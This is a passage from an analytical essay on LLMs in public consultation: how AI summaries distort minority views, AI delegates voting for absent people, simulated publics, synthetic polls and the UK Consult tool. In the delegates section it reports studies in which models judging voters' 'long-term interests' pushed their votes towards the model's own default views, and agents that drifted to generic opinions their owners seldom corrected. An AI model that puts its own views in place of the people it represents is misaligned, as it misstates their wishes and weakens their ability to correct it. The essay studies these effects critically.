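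The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison. Any short text will match common opinions better than rare ones, and a civil servant's summary might show the same gap or a larger one. The LLMs' instructions were only to write an overall summary and didn't mention minorities, so the study measured what LLMs do by default.

Newer models have replaced all 18, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on their successors. Better models would probably get higher overall scores, as the larger models usually did here. But if the gap is real, its uniformity suggests that a more capable model will not necessarily close it unless instructed to.

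### Five kinds of distortion

A coverage score shows that something has gone wrong but not what. These invented examples from the stove consultation illustrate five possibilities:

| Distortion | What people wrote | What the summary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Three people burn wood because their electricity fails every winter. | Nothing about power cuts |
| Merging distinct reasons | Fifteen people can't afford a new boiler, and fifteen distrust the pollution figures. | "Thirty respondents raised practical concerns." |
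| Softening | "My mother will freeze, and you people don't care." | "One respondent asked about the effect on older residents." |
| Wrong quantifier | Twelve of 100 people mention cost. | "Most respondents were worried about cost." |
| Official language | "I chop my own wood because I'm broke by Thursday." | "Respondents highlighted fuel affordability challenges." |

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving a group out of a summary from misreporting what the group said. Omission is the former, and the other four kinds of error are mostly mild forms of misreporting.

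When summarizing legal cases, at least, LLMs seem to leave out key information more often than they invent it. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) found this in *GAVEL*, which tested 12 leading LLMs on cases, many of them longer than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read). The models did worse on longer cases. As with the three stove summaries, checking each sentence against the source would not catch these omissions.

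A real consultation also provides evidence of omission. Canada's industry department used several LLMs to classify responses about its AI strategy, with people reviewing the work at several stages. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared 5,253 responses on two topics with the official six-sentence summaries. Each response's coverage was its embedding similarity to the closest summary sentence. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below average, which gave totals of 16.9% and 15.3%. Those totals mean little, because about 16% of any bell curve lies below that line, regardless of how good the summary is.

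The line excluded 88% of a cluster that distrusted technology and its oversight, and 79% of one that criticized how schools use educational technology, but nobody in a cluster about workforce skills. Criticism alone can't explain the pattern, because the line excluded almost nobody in a cluster of people sceptical about AI in education.

Mahajan's first version also found that the official summaries covered people worse than six randomly chosen responses would have. The abstract of a revised version, published in The Living Library's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation*, no longer supports this. The official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of the same length, although the statistical significance depended on the embedding model. They still covered the critical clusters poorly.

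Merging is harder to measure, because sensible people can disagree about whether two reasons are the same. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models distinguished supporters from opponents with average accuracies of 93 to 96%, but they were much less consistent in classifying people's reasons. All four put a comment under the same theme only 1.4% of the time, and 78% of comments were put under three or four different themes.

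One convenience-store worker objected that stocking rules would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 filed this under the burden on small stores, and Gemini filed it under wasted inventory. Both categories fit, but an official could respond to Gemini's by relaxing the rule for fresh food, while GPT-5.4's suggests no particular change. The agency's choice of model therefore partly determines which reasons get lost in a broader theme.

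Giving the models a list of 17 expert-written categories reduced the share of comments with three or four themes to 12%. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses the disagreement without resolving it. The models chose the same category as a human reader only 41 to 70% of the time, so a ministry that checks only whether its software can tell "for" from "against" will get a misleadingly good result.

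Most evidence on softening comes from other kinds of text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries toned down the anger in 56% of news articles that expressed any, and added anger to 2% of those that didn't. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) traces the effect to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. As this training progresses, summaries become more factually accurate but lose intensifiers and evaluative adjectives. For example, a summary may replace "deeply concerning" with a plain factual statement.

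LLMs do not flatten emotion in every task. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), LLMs that revised essays increased both positive and negative emotional language, whereas human editors hardly changed either. Summarizing letters is closer to the news task, so softening is the more likely risk, but a test on real consultation responses would be better evidence than this analogy. Many newspaper readers would welcome less anger, but a minister who is about to ban something needs to know how angry people are, because their anger affects whether they will comply.

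For a long time, researchers' tests would have missed wrong quantifiers. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) points out that earlier checks accepted a statement as faithful if even one source supported it. By that standard, "most respondents were worried about cost" passes if only one person was. The paper proposes also measuring prevalence, or how common each opinion in the summary is among the sources. DeliberationBank's instructions told the LLMs to give any statistics as percentages, but none of its four dimensions measures whether the percentages were right. Vague words are a problem even when accurate, since "some respondents" is true of both 2 people in 100 and 60 in 100.

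LLMs shift into official language most clearly when they write comments themselves. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and asked LLMs to give feedback on proposed rules. Only 18 to 30% of the LLMs' feedback matched anything that real commenters had said. The feedback was general, with few of the citations, specific details and personal experiences that people offered. Most of the models agreed with government commenters more than with other groups. They endorsed up to 68% of government commenters' claims and as few as 26% of labour unions' claims. The study tested writing rather than summarizing, but it suggests that LLMs will also fall back on official language when they paraphrase.

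One of the food-benefits comments supported fresh fruit and vegetables in "food deserts". All four LLMs first labelled it as a comment about access to healthy food, but Llama changed its label to "Food Equity" after receiving the other models' labels.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that this kind of translation can help marginalized people to be understood, because deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning over stories and an LLM can turn a personal story into a structured argument. This is a good reason to offer people the tool before they submit a comment, when they can reject a version that misses the point. The argument is weaker when a ministry translates the comments afterwards. The man who is broke by Thursday never sees the phrase "fuel affordability challenges", which omits that he gets his fuel free. Because his fuel is free, a subsidy for cleaner fuel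 might not help him.

### What reduces the distortion

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested this with political tweets and product reviews, mixed in known proportions to check whether each side got its share of the summary. Adding "be fair with your output" had almost no effect. On one measure of unfairness, where lower is better, GPT-4o-mini's score went from 30.8 to 30.7 and GPT-4o's from 28.4 to 29.7.

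Having the model first count how many texts took each side worked better. GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 27.3, and to 25.9 when it also had to reason step by step. But counting made a small Llama model considerably worse, raising its score from 28.0 to 33.9. These models are now old, and current ones may count more reliably. Even with better counting, somebody has to choose the categories, and the traffic objectors would fit neither "for the ban" nor "against the ban".

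Another approach uses a formula instead of an LLM to determine what the group thinks. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. Their system records each critic's verdict on seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. The formula then finds the overall verdict that conflicts least with the critics' verdicts, and an LLM puts it into words. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without the formula, but others did much worse. With the formula, results were consistently good across models.

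The formula still needs a rule for measuring conflict. Suppose seven critics like the plot and three don't. A rule that adds up the disagreements counts three against "good plot" and seven against "bad plot", so the summary praises the plot and leaves out the three critics' opinion. If the rule instead minimizes the largest disagreement with any one critic, the two verdicts tie and the system averages them into a mixed opinion. It would do the same if 99 critics liked the plot and one didn't. The advantage of the formula is that a ministry has to choose the rule openly.

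A ministry can also choose which opinions the LLM reads. The method in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) selects a small set of opinions that matches the whole collection in sentiment and topic, and the LLM summarizes only those. On reviews, social media posts and peer-support discussions, the summaries reflected the range of opinion better and overemphasized the majority less than when the LLM read everything. This should help large minorities more than tiny ones. If 20 of 10,000 letters expressed a view, a proportional set of 100 would include an average of only 0.2 of them, so the view would probably be left out.

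Summarizing each group of respondents separately would guarantee every group some space. But a person or model must first define the groups, and the four LLMs that read the food-benefits comments defined very different ones.

Developers can also train models to summarize more fairly. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) altered sets of documents to produce pairs of summaries, then trained models to prefer the fairer summary in each pair. Their method beat strong alternatives without lowering the quality of the summaries. A ministry that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can ask vendors whether they have used similar training.

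Respondents can correct a summary if they see it. Tessler and colleagues report that in the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority's influence on the text grew after group members criticized the first draft.

The last option is to quote a selection of respondents' own words without rewriting them, which avoids softening and official language. In Mahajan's revised analysis, extracts no longer than the official Canadian summaries covered people better on average, and also better covered the people the summaries had covered worst. The test used responses that were not used to choose the extracts, so the improvement did not come just from people matching their own words.

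Choosing extracts also requires rules. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several ways of selecting opinions from real online discussions and found that none was best on every democratic criterion. Rules that favor consensus can drop minority opinions, while rules that favor variety can give space to opinions with little support. When only about one to five opinions could be selected, the best compromise was a rule that assigns roughly equal numbers of participants to each selected opinion and avoids near-duplicates. Using that rule requires data on which opinions each participant approves of. Most written consultations don't collect this data, so a ministry that publishes quotations would still have to find out how many people agree with each one.

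## AI delegates and simulated publics: how well they stand in for people

An AI stand-in answers questions that people have not answered, so unlike a summary, it cannot be checked against their original replies. The owner of an AI delegate can at least read what it said in her name and correct it. A good delegate therefore needs to predict its owner's views well, and its owner needs to correct it when it is wrong. Nobody is in a position to correct a simulated public in this way. If a simulated 50-year-old farmer supports a stove ban, no real farmer will find out and complain, so the only reason to trust a simulated public is the accuracy of its predictions.

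### A target for AI delegates

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that testing whether a delegate says what its owner would have said is both too strict and too lenient. The test is too strict because a delegate can phrase an objection differently without changing anything that matters. It is also too lenient, since a small error in an early remark can change the draft that everybody responds to next.

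They propose judging delegates by the outcome instead. Suppose a resident misses a meeting and a delegate takes her place. The delegate represents her well if the group reaches the same result it would have reached with her in the room. Let *V* be the members' expected satisfaction with the final result when everyone attends in person, and *V′* their expected satisfaction when delegates replace some of them. The delegates' error is the largest gap between *V* and *V′* under any of the decision procedures they might face. A perfect delegate has an error of zero, even if its words are nothing like its owner's.

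Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from the Habermas Machine experiments, covering 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people. Each delegate read the question, a member's own opinion and the group's draft statement, then tried to write the critique that the member would have written. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one man had warned that rich people would leave the country if the tax was too severe. The larger of two trained delegates agreed with the draft but gave the same warning. The smaller one wrote only that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well".

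When trained delegates supplied the critiques, the final statements scored about as well as those based on the real critiques. Statements scored clearly lower when untrained models replaced the whole group. But the scores came from another AI model's predictions of how much each member would agree, not from the members themselves. The delegates also had an easy task, because each member had already written an opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the delegates to simulate and improve decision procedures, not to replace people who should be accountable for a decision.

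One of their results shows a weakness in judging delegates by outcomes. When a delegate replaced only one member, the final statement changed little, even if the delegate was poor. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques, so a delegate could garble a lone dissenter's objection and still pass a test based on outcomes. The formal definition guards against this by taking the worst case over a range of procedures, but the experiment used only one.

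### Predicting votes on new questions

Most proposals for AI delegates would have the delegate vote on questions its owner has never discussed. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested how well LLMs could predict people's policy choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a public website, 267 volunteers chose the policy they preferred from each pair they were shown, making 8,719 choices in all. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six LLMs on data from half of the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from short profiles that included age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

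The best model, LLaMA-2, correctly predicted 76.7% of people's choices between two proposals, followed by GPT 3.5 Turbo with 70.4%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so 76.7% is equivalent to knowing 53% of the answers and guessing the rest. A harder baseline to beat is party loyalty, which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. The LLMs beat this baseline in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that the party loyalty rule couldn't be applied, the LLMs still predicted 65 to 77% of choices correctly.

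All six models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one. Some also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, in some cases more than 30% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. But the more important limit is that the models predicted people's choices from their demographics, without data on any choices those people had made. That is very different from representing someone who has explained her views.

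The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. A random 5% of the 267 volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among the whole group. Adding an LLM's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. With a random 25% of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Errors in predicting individual votes may cancel out in a total, as long as they don't all lean the same way.

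The thesis also applies the idea to political parties. Agents built from the records of Swiss lawmakers deliberated with other agents from the same party about twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The resulting statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, though mainly for left and centre-leaning parties. This use is relatively safe because a party that dislikes how the agents represent it can object publicly.

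### When a delegate judges what is good for you

A representative can follow people's wishes or use its own judgment about their interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs in both roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then cast policy votes on behalf of these people, either by predicting how each person would vote or by working out what would be best for them.

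In one version of the second method, the model scores from 0 to 100 how well off a person would be in each of the next six five-year periods, for a yes vote and for a no vote. It multiplies each score by a weight αᵗ, where *t* runs from 0 for the first period to 5 for the last, and adds them up. The higher total decides the vote. Suppose a woman would have to replace her heating if the stove ban passed. The model might score a yes vote 30, 50, 60, 60, 60 and 60, and a no vote 50 throughout. If α is 1, so that all periods count equally, yes wins by 320 to 300. If α is 0.5, no wins by about 98 to 83. Her vote therefore depends on α, which someone else will probably choose.

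Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own default answer, without mentioning any voter. On contested questions, giving more weight to the long term moved votes towards that default. Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The change was much larger for some people than for others:

| Imaginary voters | Votes matching the model's default when it predicts their vote | When it judges their long-term interests |
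|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On questions where experts largely agree, the same method moved votes towards the experts' position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit to weigh against the bias. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on these questions, so the experiment can't show whether the models used expert knowledge on the voters' behalf or just voted for their own defaults on both kinds of question.

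Because the voters were imaginary, nobody can say which votes would have been right for them. GPT-4o may also have written its Republicans as caricatures, which would make the 19% too low and the rise too steep. The direction of the result is still worrying for anyone who wants a delegate to use its judgment. Republicans would have more to correct than Democrats. If many people used such delegates, the company that supplied the model would influence millions of votes without having to persuade the voters.

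### Habermolt: delegates that act while their owners are away

The best evidence on AI delegates with real owners comes from *Habermolt*, a public website where agents deliberate for people who are absent. It works like this:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views.
2. At intervals she has chosen, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient.
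3. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the group statements on offer, and may add a statement of its own.
4. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks a winner from the rankings. The site recalculates the result whenever an agent joins or a user changes something.
5. A weekly email shows the user one of her agent's recent actions, chosen by an LLM as the likeliest to misrepresent her.

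A user can also send her agent into a particular debate, after it interviews her about the topic. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

The researchers first asked whether the agents' opinions were as varied as their owners'. They couldn't measure this directly, so they used embeddings to compare the opinions within each debate, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have nearly the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745. Opinions based on an interview about the topic were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own in one debate opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

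Giving agents longer notes did not help, and agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). Changing the model may not help either, because opinions were just as alike (a similarity of 0.747) among agents that users ran themselves, probably on a variety of models. A likely explanation is that agents fall back on LLMs' usual answer when their notes contain little about a topic. This would be the same drift towards a default that Fulay and colleagues found, although here nobody had told the agents to use their own judgment.

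The comparison is weak, though, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. People who sit through an interview may also care more about the topic and already have more distinctive views. Similar opinions can be accurate if the users really agree, but it is hard to believe that 36 people would all have started their opinions with the same four words.

### Statements that agents accept and statements a minister can use

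The researchers next compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the same opinions from ten debates. They wanted a statement that agents would recognize as their own and that a policymaker could act on. For the first quality, an LLM judge read each agent's profile and opinion and chose between the new statement and a plain one that an LLM had written in a single step. For the second, a judge scored the statement from 1, a pure principle, to 5, a drafted policy. Two LLMs served as judges, and they gave rather different verdicts:

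| How the statement came about | Preferred to the plain statement: GPT judge | Claude judge | Specific enough to act on, out of 5: GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements (Habermolt's method) | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One LLM writes it, with an instruction to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

These two aims understandably conflict. Almost everybody in the stove consultation could accept "cities should have cleaner air, and nobody should be left cold", but the minister would learn nothing from it. She could act on "the ministry should ban wood-burning stoves in 2029 and exempt homes with no other heating", but 30 opponents would reject it. The researchers conclude that a designer has to choose a point between the two aims.

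How much support a designer loses by using specific wording is less clear. It lost the support of most agents according to the GPT judge, but reduced support by only six percentage points according to the Claude judge. Neither judge consulted users, so the table shows only two LLMs' conflicting predictions of how agents would react. One proposal in the paper is to have an LLM make the winning statement more specific. That could work, but users or their agents would need to approve the result again, because people are likely to dispute the added details.

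### Most users never correct their agents

Habermolt users can edit everything their agents produce, including opinions, rankings and notes. But of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had ever revised one.

This number matters because a delegate differs from a simulation mainly in that the person can correct it. Some of the other 83 may have read their agents' work and been satisfied, while others may never have looked. Nothing on the site distinguishes the two groups, and a government that used such a system would be tempted to treat everyone in them as satisfied. The weekly email helps only a little, because the LLM that picks the riskiest action compares that action with the agent's own notes, so an opinion that repeats a mistake in the notes will look faithful.

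When a user corrects her agent, the correction usually changes the notes and so affects future debates, but the opinions the agent has already given elsewhere stay as they are unless she finds and edits them one by one. The site also doesn't record whether she revised an opinion because the agent got it wrong or because she changed her mind.

The researchers suggest prompting people while they are already on the site and sending more reminders. For an official decision, it would be safer to count opinions that owners have confirmed separately from those they haven't. If 900 agents support a bill and only 60 owners have looked at what their agents said, a minister ought to know both numbers. Asking owners to check would make delegates less convenient, but it is much more reasonable to treat a delegate's vote as its owner's once she has seen it.

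### How to build a simulated public

Unlike AI delegates, the members of a simulated public have no owners. The builder first writes a set of profiles that matches the population's mix of ages, regions, incomes and party loyalties, then turns each profile into an instruction, such as "Answer as a 58-year-old woman who rents a house in rural Wales and usually votes Labour." An LLM answers the survey question once for each profile, and the builder adds up the answers as a pollster would. Some versions replace the invented profile with a real person's earlier survey answers or an interview. Even then, that person normally never sees what the LLM says for them.

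This method, often called silicon sampling, has become popular partly because of the cost of polling people. The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) notes that fewer people now respond to surveys, which makes polling far more expensive. The method has also attracted investors, and Aaru, a company that sells simulated research, recently reached a $1 billion valuation, according to Silver Bulletin's *ai polls are fake polls*.

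In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 personal backstories and had it answer as those people. They reported that it could "accurately emulate response distributions from a wide variety of human subgroups" (quoted in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*). But in 2024 Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated samples can match a group's average answer but lose most of the variation around it. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that giving LLMs demographic identities flattens the differences within each group and can misportray the group as a whole.

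A simulated public can match the average opinion of a real one but miss how divided people are. If half of a village loves a planned wind farm and the other half hates it, the average opinion is neutral. A simulated village in which everyone is indifferent has the same average, but a minister who trusted it would be unprepared for the strong disagreement at the public meeting.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports a related error. Artificial respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Suppose 60 of 100 city residents support the stove ban and 40 of 100 rural residents do. A simulation might report 95 and 5. It would get total support right, at 50%, but it would miss 35 city opponents and 35 rural supporters, and the ministry would think that city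 and rural residents disagreed almost completely.

Simulating more people doesn't correct a model's errors about them. By the usual formula, a poll of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but that formula covers only chance variation from random sampling. If a model is wrong about rural voters, simulating 10,000 of them gives a precise but wrong estimate of their views.

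### A test against real elections

Elections are an unusually clear test because the real result comes on a known date. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data with averages of real polls from the same day in 14 races. For the margin between the two parties, the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large misses more weight, was 8.3 points for the simulated data and 6.4 for the polling averages.

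Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also covered only fourteen races, and an average of several polls is usually harder to beat than a single poll. The simulation's error was only about 30% larger, which some buyers might accept for a much lower price.

However, a Senate vote should be among the easier things to simulate, because Americans vote closely along party lines and there are decades of results to learn from. A ministry is more likely to ask about something new, such as a ban on stoves, which has no long record and no later vote to reveal the simulation's errors. Doing reasonably well on elections doesn't show that a simulation can answer such questions. Smith and the other Pew researchers tested opinion questions directly, and the poor results they found are a better guide for a ministry.

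### Artificial groups and the problem of easy agreement

AI agents can also simulate whole discussions, for instance to try to predict how a citizens' assembly would end. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with 100 real online groups that had worked on a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show letters or numbers, and people must decide which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as that a vowel always has an even number on its back. For this rule, the right choice is every vowel and every odd number. Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion, and then had the agents discuss the puzzle.

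Shao counted how often every member of a group ended with the same answer. In the raw data, this happened in only 24% of the human groups. But about a fifth of the people never posted, and the records carried their old answers forward, whereas the agents almost always posted. The fairer comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person took part, and 51.1% of those human groups reached full consensus. The agents, all running on a DeepSeek model, reached it 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

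Agreement among the agents did not mean they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model couldn't rely on the puzzle's famous answer, 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, agreement depended heavily on agents reading each other's messages. On the original puzzle, with the same number of rounds, full consensus fell from 87% to 31% when they could not. Each agent started from a real person's answer, but the groups still reached different results, which is the kind of error Jarrett and colleagues had in mind when they argued that matching individual remarks is not enough.

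Few political questions have a logically correct answer, so these figures don't carry over directly. Shao also tested the agents on a question without a correct answer, using a discussion in which 20 Japanese students in five groups had debated the ethics of using AI in hiring. This time the agents converged less than the students and changed their starting opinions less. Twenty people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Shao presents the contrast as exploratory. But if the error does change direction with the task, a ministry can't correct a simulated assembly's results by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement.

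### When simulated results appear as public opinion

In March 2026 the American news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, whose respondents were LLMs. Axios later added an editor's note explaining that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm", as Tangermann describes in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*. Most Americans may well trust their doctors, but anyone who read the original story would have believed that real people had been surveyed.

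Mixing real and artificial respondents is harder to spot. Silver Bulletin reports that around the same time the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people, so that agents made up 23% of the combined sample. If the real people had split evenly on a question and 80% of the agents had said yes, the published result would have been 57% yes. The poll would also seem more reliable, because the usual margin of error is 5.1 points for 373 people and 4.4 for 487, but the agents' answers contain no new information about what the public thinks.

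Pollsters have started to set limits, though so far more for fake polls than for simulated ones. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a firm called Median Strategies admitted inventing polls in two prominent races, which it called a "short-term social experiment". AAPOR (2026), the leading American association of survey researchers, condemned the firm and stated that "legitimate polls are based on responses from the public". Taken literally, that statement also excludes silicon samples. But AAPOR was responding to fabrication, and a company that openly describes its method could argue that it hasn't fabricated anything.

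FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, says in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it will leave synthetic polls out. The survey organisation NORC argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. Organisations that depend on human respondents could be expected to take this position, which is one more reason to look at the evidence rather than their statements.

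A simple disclosure rule would require writers to attribute a predicted opinion to the model that produced it. They would write "An AI model predicts that most people trust their doctors" instead of "Most people trust their doctors," so that readers can ask how good the model is. The attribution has to be in the sentence that others will quote, because a methods note at the bottom of the page won't be quoted with it.

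### Conditions for simulating people in policy

Accurate simulations could do harm too. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a model of how immigrants behave. A government could use it to design better housing and health services, or to find the most effective way of deporting people. Better predictions would help with both. They propose three conditions for letting simulations inform important decisions:

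- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings. Past records reflect past discrimination, so a model can match them perfectly and still be misleading. Someone must also check it against what members of the group report about their own lives.
- Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Members should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and should be able to contest the interpretation before it influences a recommendation.
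- Somebody must be accountable. The official record should name who made each important choice, an independent party should do the validation, and people affected should have a way to challenge the result.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they tested it and how others have used it.

These conditions would bring back people who can object, whom a simulated public lacks, but they would also remove much of the simulation's appeal. A ministry that has recruited enough immigrants to design and check a simulation could ask them directly what they think of the policy. The simulation would still save effort if the ministry wanted to compare 50 versions of the policy and couldn't ask the same people about all of them. The second condition also has a problem. Luo and colleagues count any divergence between a model and a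 community's own reports as a failure of the model, but the few members who take part may not be typical of the community either.

Some simulations avoid most of these problems because they make no claim about what anybody wants. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with officials who plan for emergencies. One of them explained that the simulations didn't affect the policy, which was to protect life and property, but helped find better procedures for carrying it out. For example, if simulated crowds keep getting stuck at the same exit, officials can send someone to inspect it.

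### If the alternative is silence

The best argument for AI stand-ins is that the people they replace would usually have had no say. Very few citizens can read every bill, attend meetings on weekday evenings or answer a 40-page consultation. Comparing an AI delegate with an attentive citizen is unfair if the person it represents would realistically not have taken part.

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) uses this argument to defend a form of the proxy voting that Schneier and Sanders describe. Each citizen would decide how much freedom to give her agent and when to vote herself. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who works for a client without being a copy of her. He assumes that developers will first solve the problems of error and bias.

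A calculation shows why the argument deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and the 100 who attend a meeting support a new road by 70 to 30. Only 40% of the 900 who stay at home support it, so true support is 43%, compared with 70% at the meeting. If everyone at home had a delegate that voted correctly 77% of the time, about as often as the best model in Brazil, with errors equally likely in both directions, measured support among the absent would be 44.6%. Combined with the votes at the meeting, that would put total support at 47%. The delegates would cast more than 200 wrong votes, but the total would correctly show that most residents don't support the road, which the meeting alone would not.

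The result depends on the errors falling on both sides. Suppose instead that the model behind the delegates favours roads by default. The delegates vote correctly for every supporter but misreport a third of the opponents. They are now right 80% of the time, more often than before, but they report 60% support among the absent, which brings the total to 61%. The town builds a road that most people oppose, and the decision looks far more democratic than one made by 100 people at a meeting, because all 1,000 residents have apparently voted. Overall accuracy therefore can't settle whether using delegates is better than leaving absent residents unrepresented. Someone also has to check which way the delegates err, and the experiments with Republican and low-income voters suggest that the errors may well fall mostly on one side.

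Lavi discusses further objections about populism, privacy and power. People who only have to state an opinion may be careless about its consequences, so Lavi would keep constitutional limits that ordinary votes cannot change. A good delegate also needs a detailed record of its owner's politics, which threatens the secrecy of the ballot. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect their secrets online, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. That is not very reassuring, since a secret ballot also protects people from their employers and their families. Lavi admits that the proposal is close to paradoxical, because leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own position to it, but answers that even a small chance of this is worth working for.

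Towns have other ways to hear from residents who would otherwise stay silent. They can text them one question, pay them to attend a meeting, or hold it on a Saturday. An AI delegate can ask its owner about a road proposal and abstain if she doesn't reply. The argument that a delegate is better than silence is strongest where such measures have failed, or where there are too many decisions to ask people about each one.

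The case is much weaker for simulated publics, because the people who had no say before still have none. No resident gains a vote, a way to object or even the knowledge that someone has predicted her opinion. A simulation can still suggest whom to ask. If simulated tenants keep objecting to the stove ban because their landlords control the heating, and nobody has mentioned this in a letter, the ministry can call some real tenants to check whether it is true.

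## AI in real public consultations

Officials increasingly use AI to sort the responses people send to public consultations. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of manual analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the government, built Consult to do much of this work for less money. The same team evaluated the tool, so the evaluation was not independent, but the team published enough detail for outsiders to reach their own conclusions.

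### How Consult sorts responses

Consult does not write a prose summary like the ones in the DeliberationBank study. It lists the themes in the answers to each question and counts how many answers mention each theme. Officials then write the report. DSIT's *Consult*, a 2025 record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the team's later evaluations describe these steps:

1. An LLM classifies each answer as for or against the proposal.
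2. It reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
3. It merges similar themes and rewords any that take a side, so that the labels are neutral. In a consultation about advertising unhealthy food, one theme might be "freedom of choice".
4. Officials who work on the policy review the list. They can merge, split, add or rename themes before they sign it off.
5. The LLM goes through all the answers again and maps each one to the themes it mentions. An answer can have several themes or none.
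6. Officials check some or all of this mapping. A dashboard shows how common each theme is and lets them read the original answers.

At the time of the 2025 record, Consult ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Officials who sign off on the themes have a lot of influence over what the public appears to have said. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes officials reviewing themes for a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult had proposed a single theme for "all protected characteristics", the traits covered by discrimination law, such as age and disability. The officials split it into one theme per characteristic, so that the final count could separate concerns about disabled people from concerns about older people. They could just as easily have merged an awkward theme into a bland one. Respondents would not have known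 unless the government published the original list next to the final one.

The officials found sign-off exhausting. It took several rounds, and they worried about making mistakes because they could not edit the themes afterwards. After checking the answers, they thought they should have trusted the AI's first list more. Trusting it more may save time, but officials know which decisions a minister has to make, and Consult has that information only if its instructions include it.

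### What an F1 score measures

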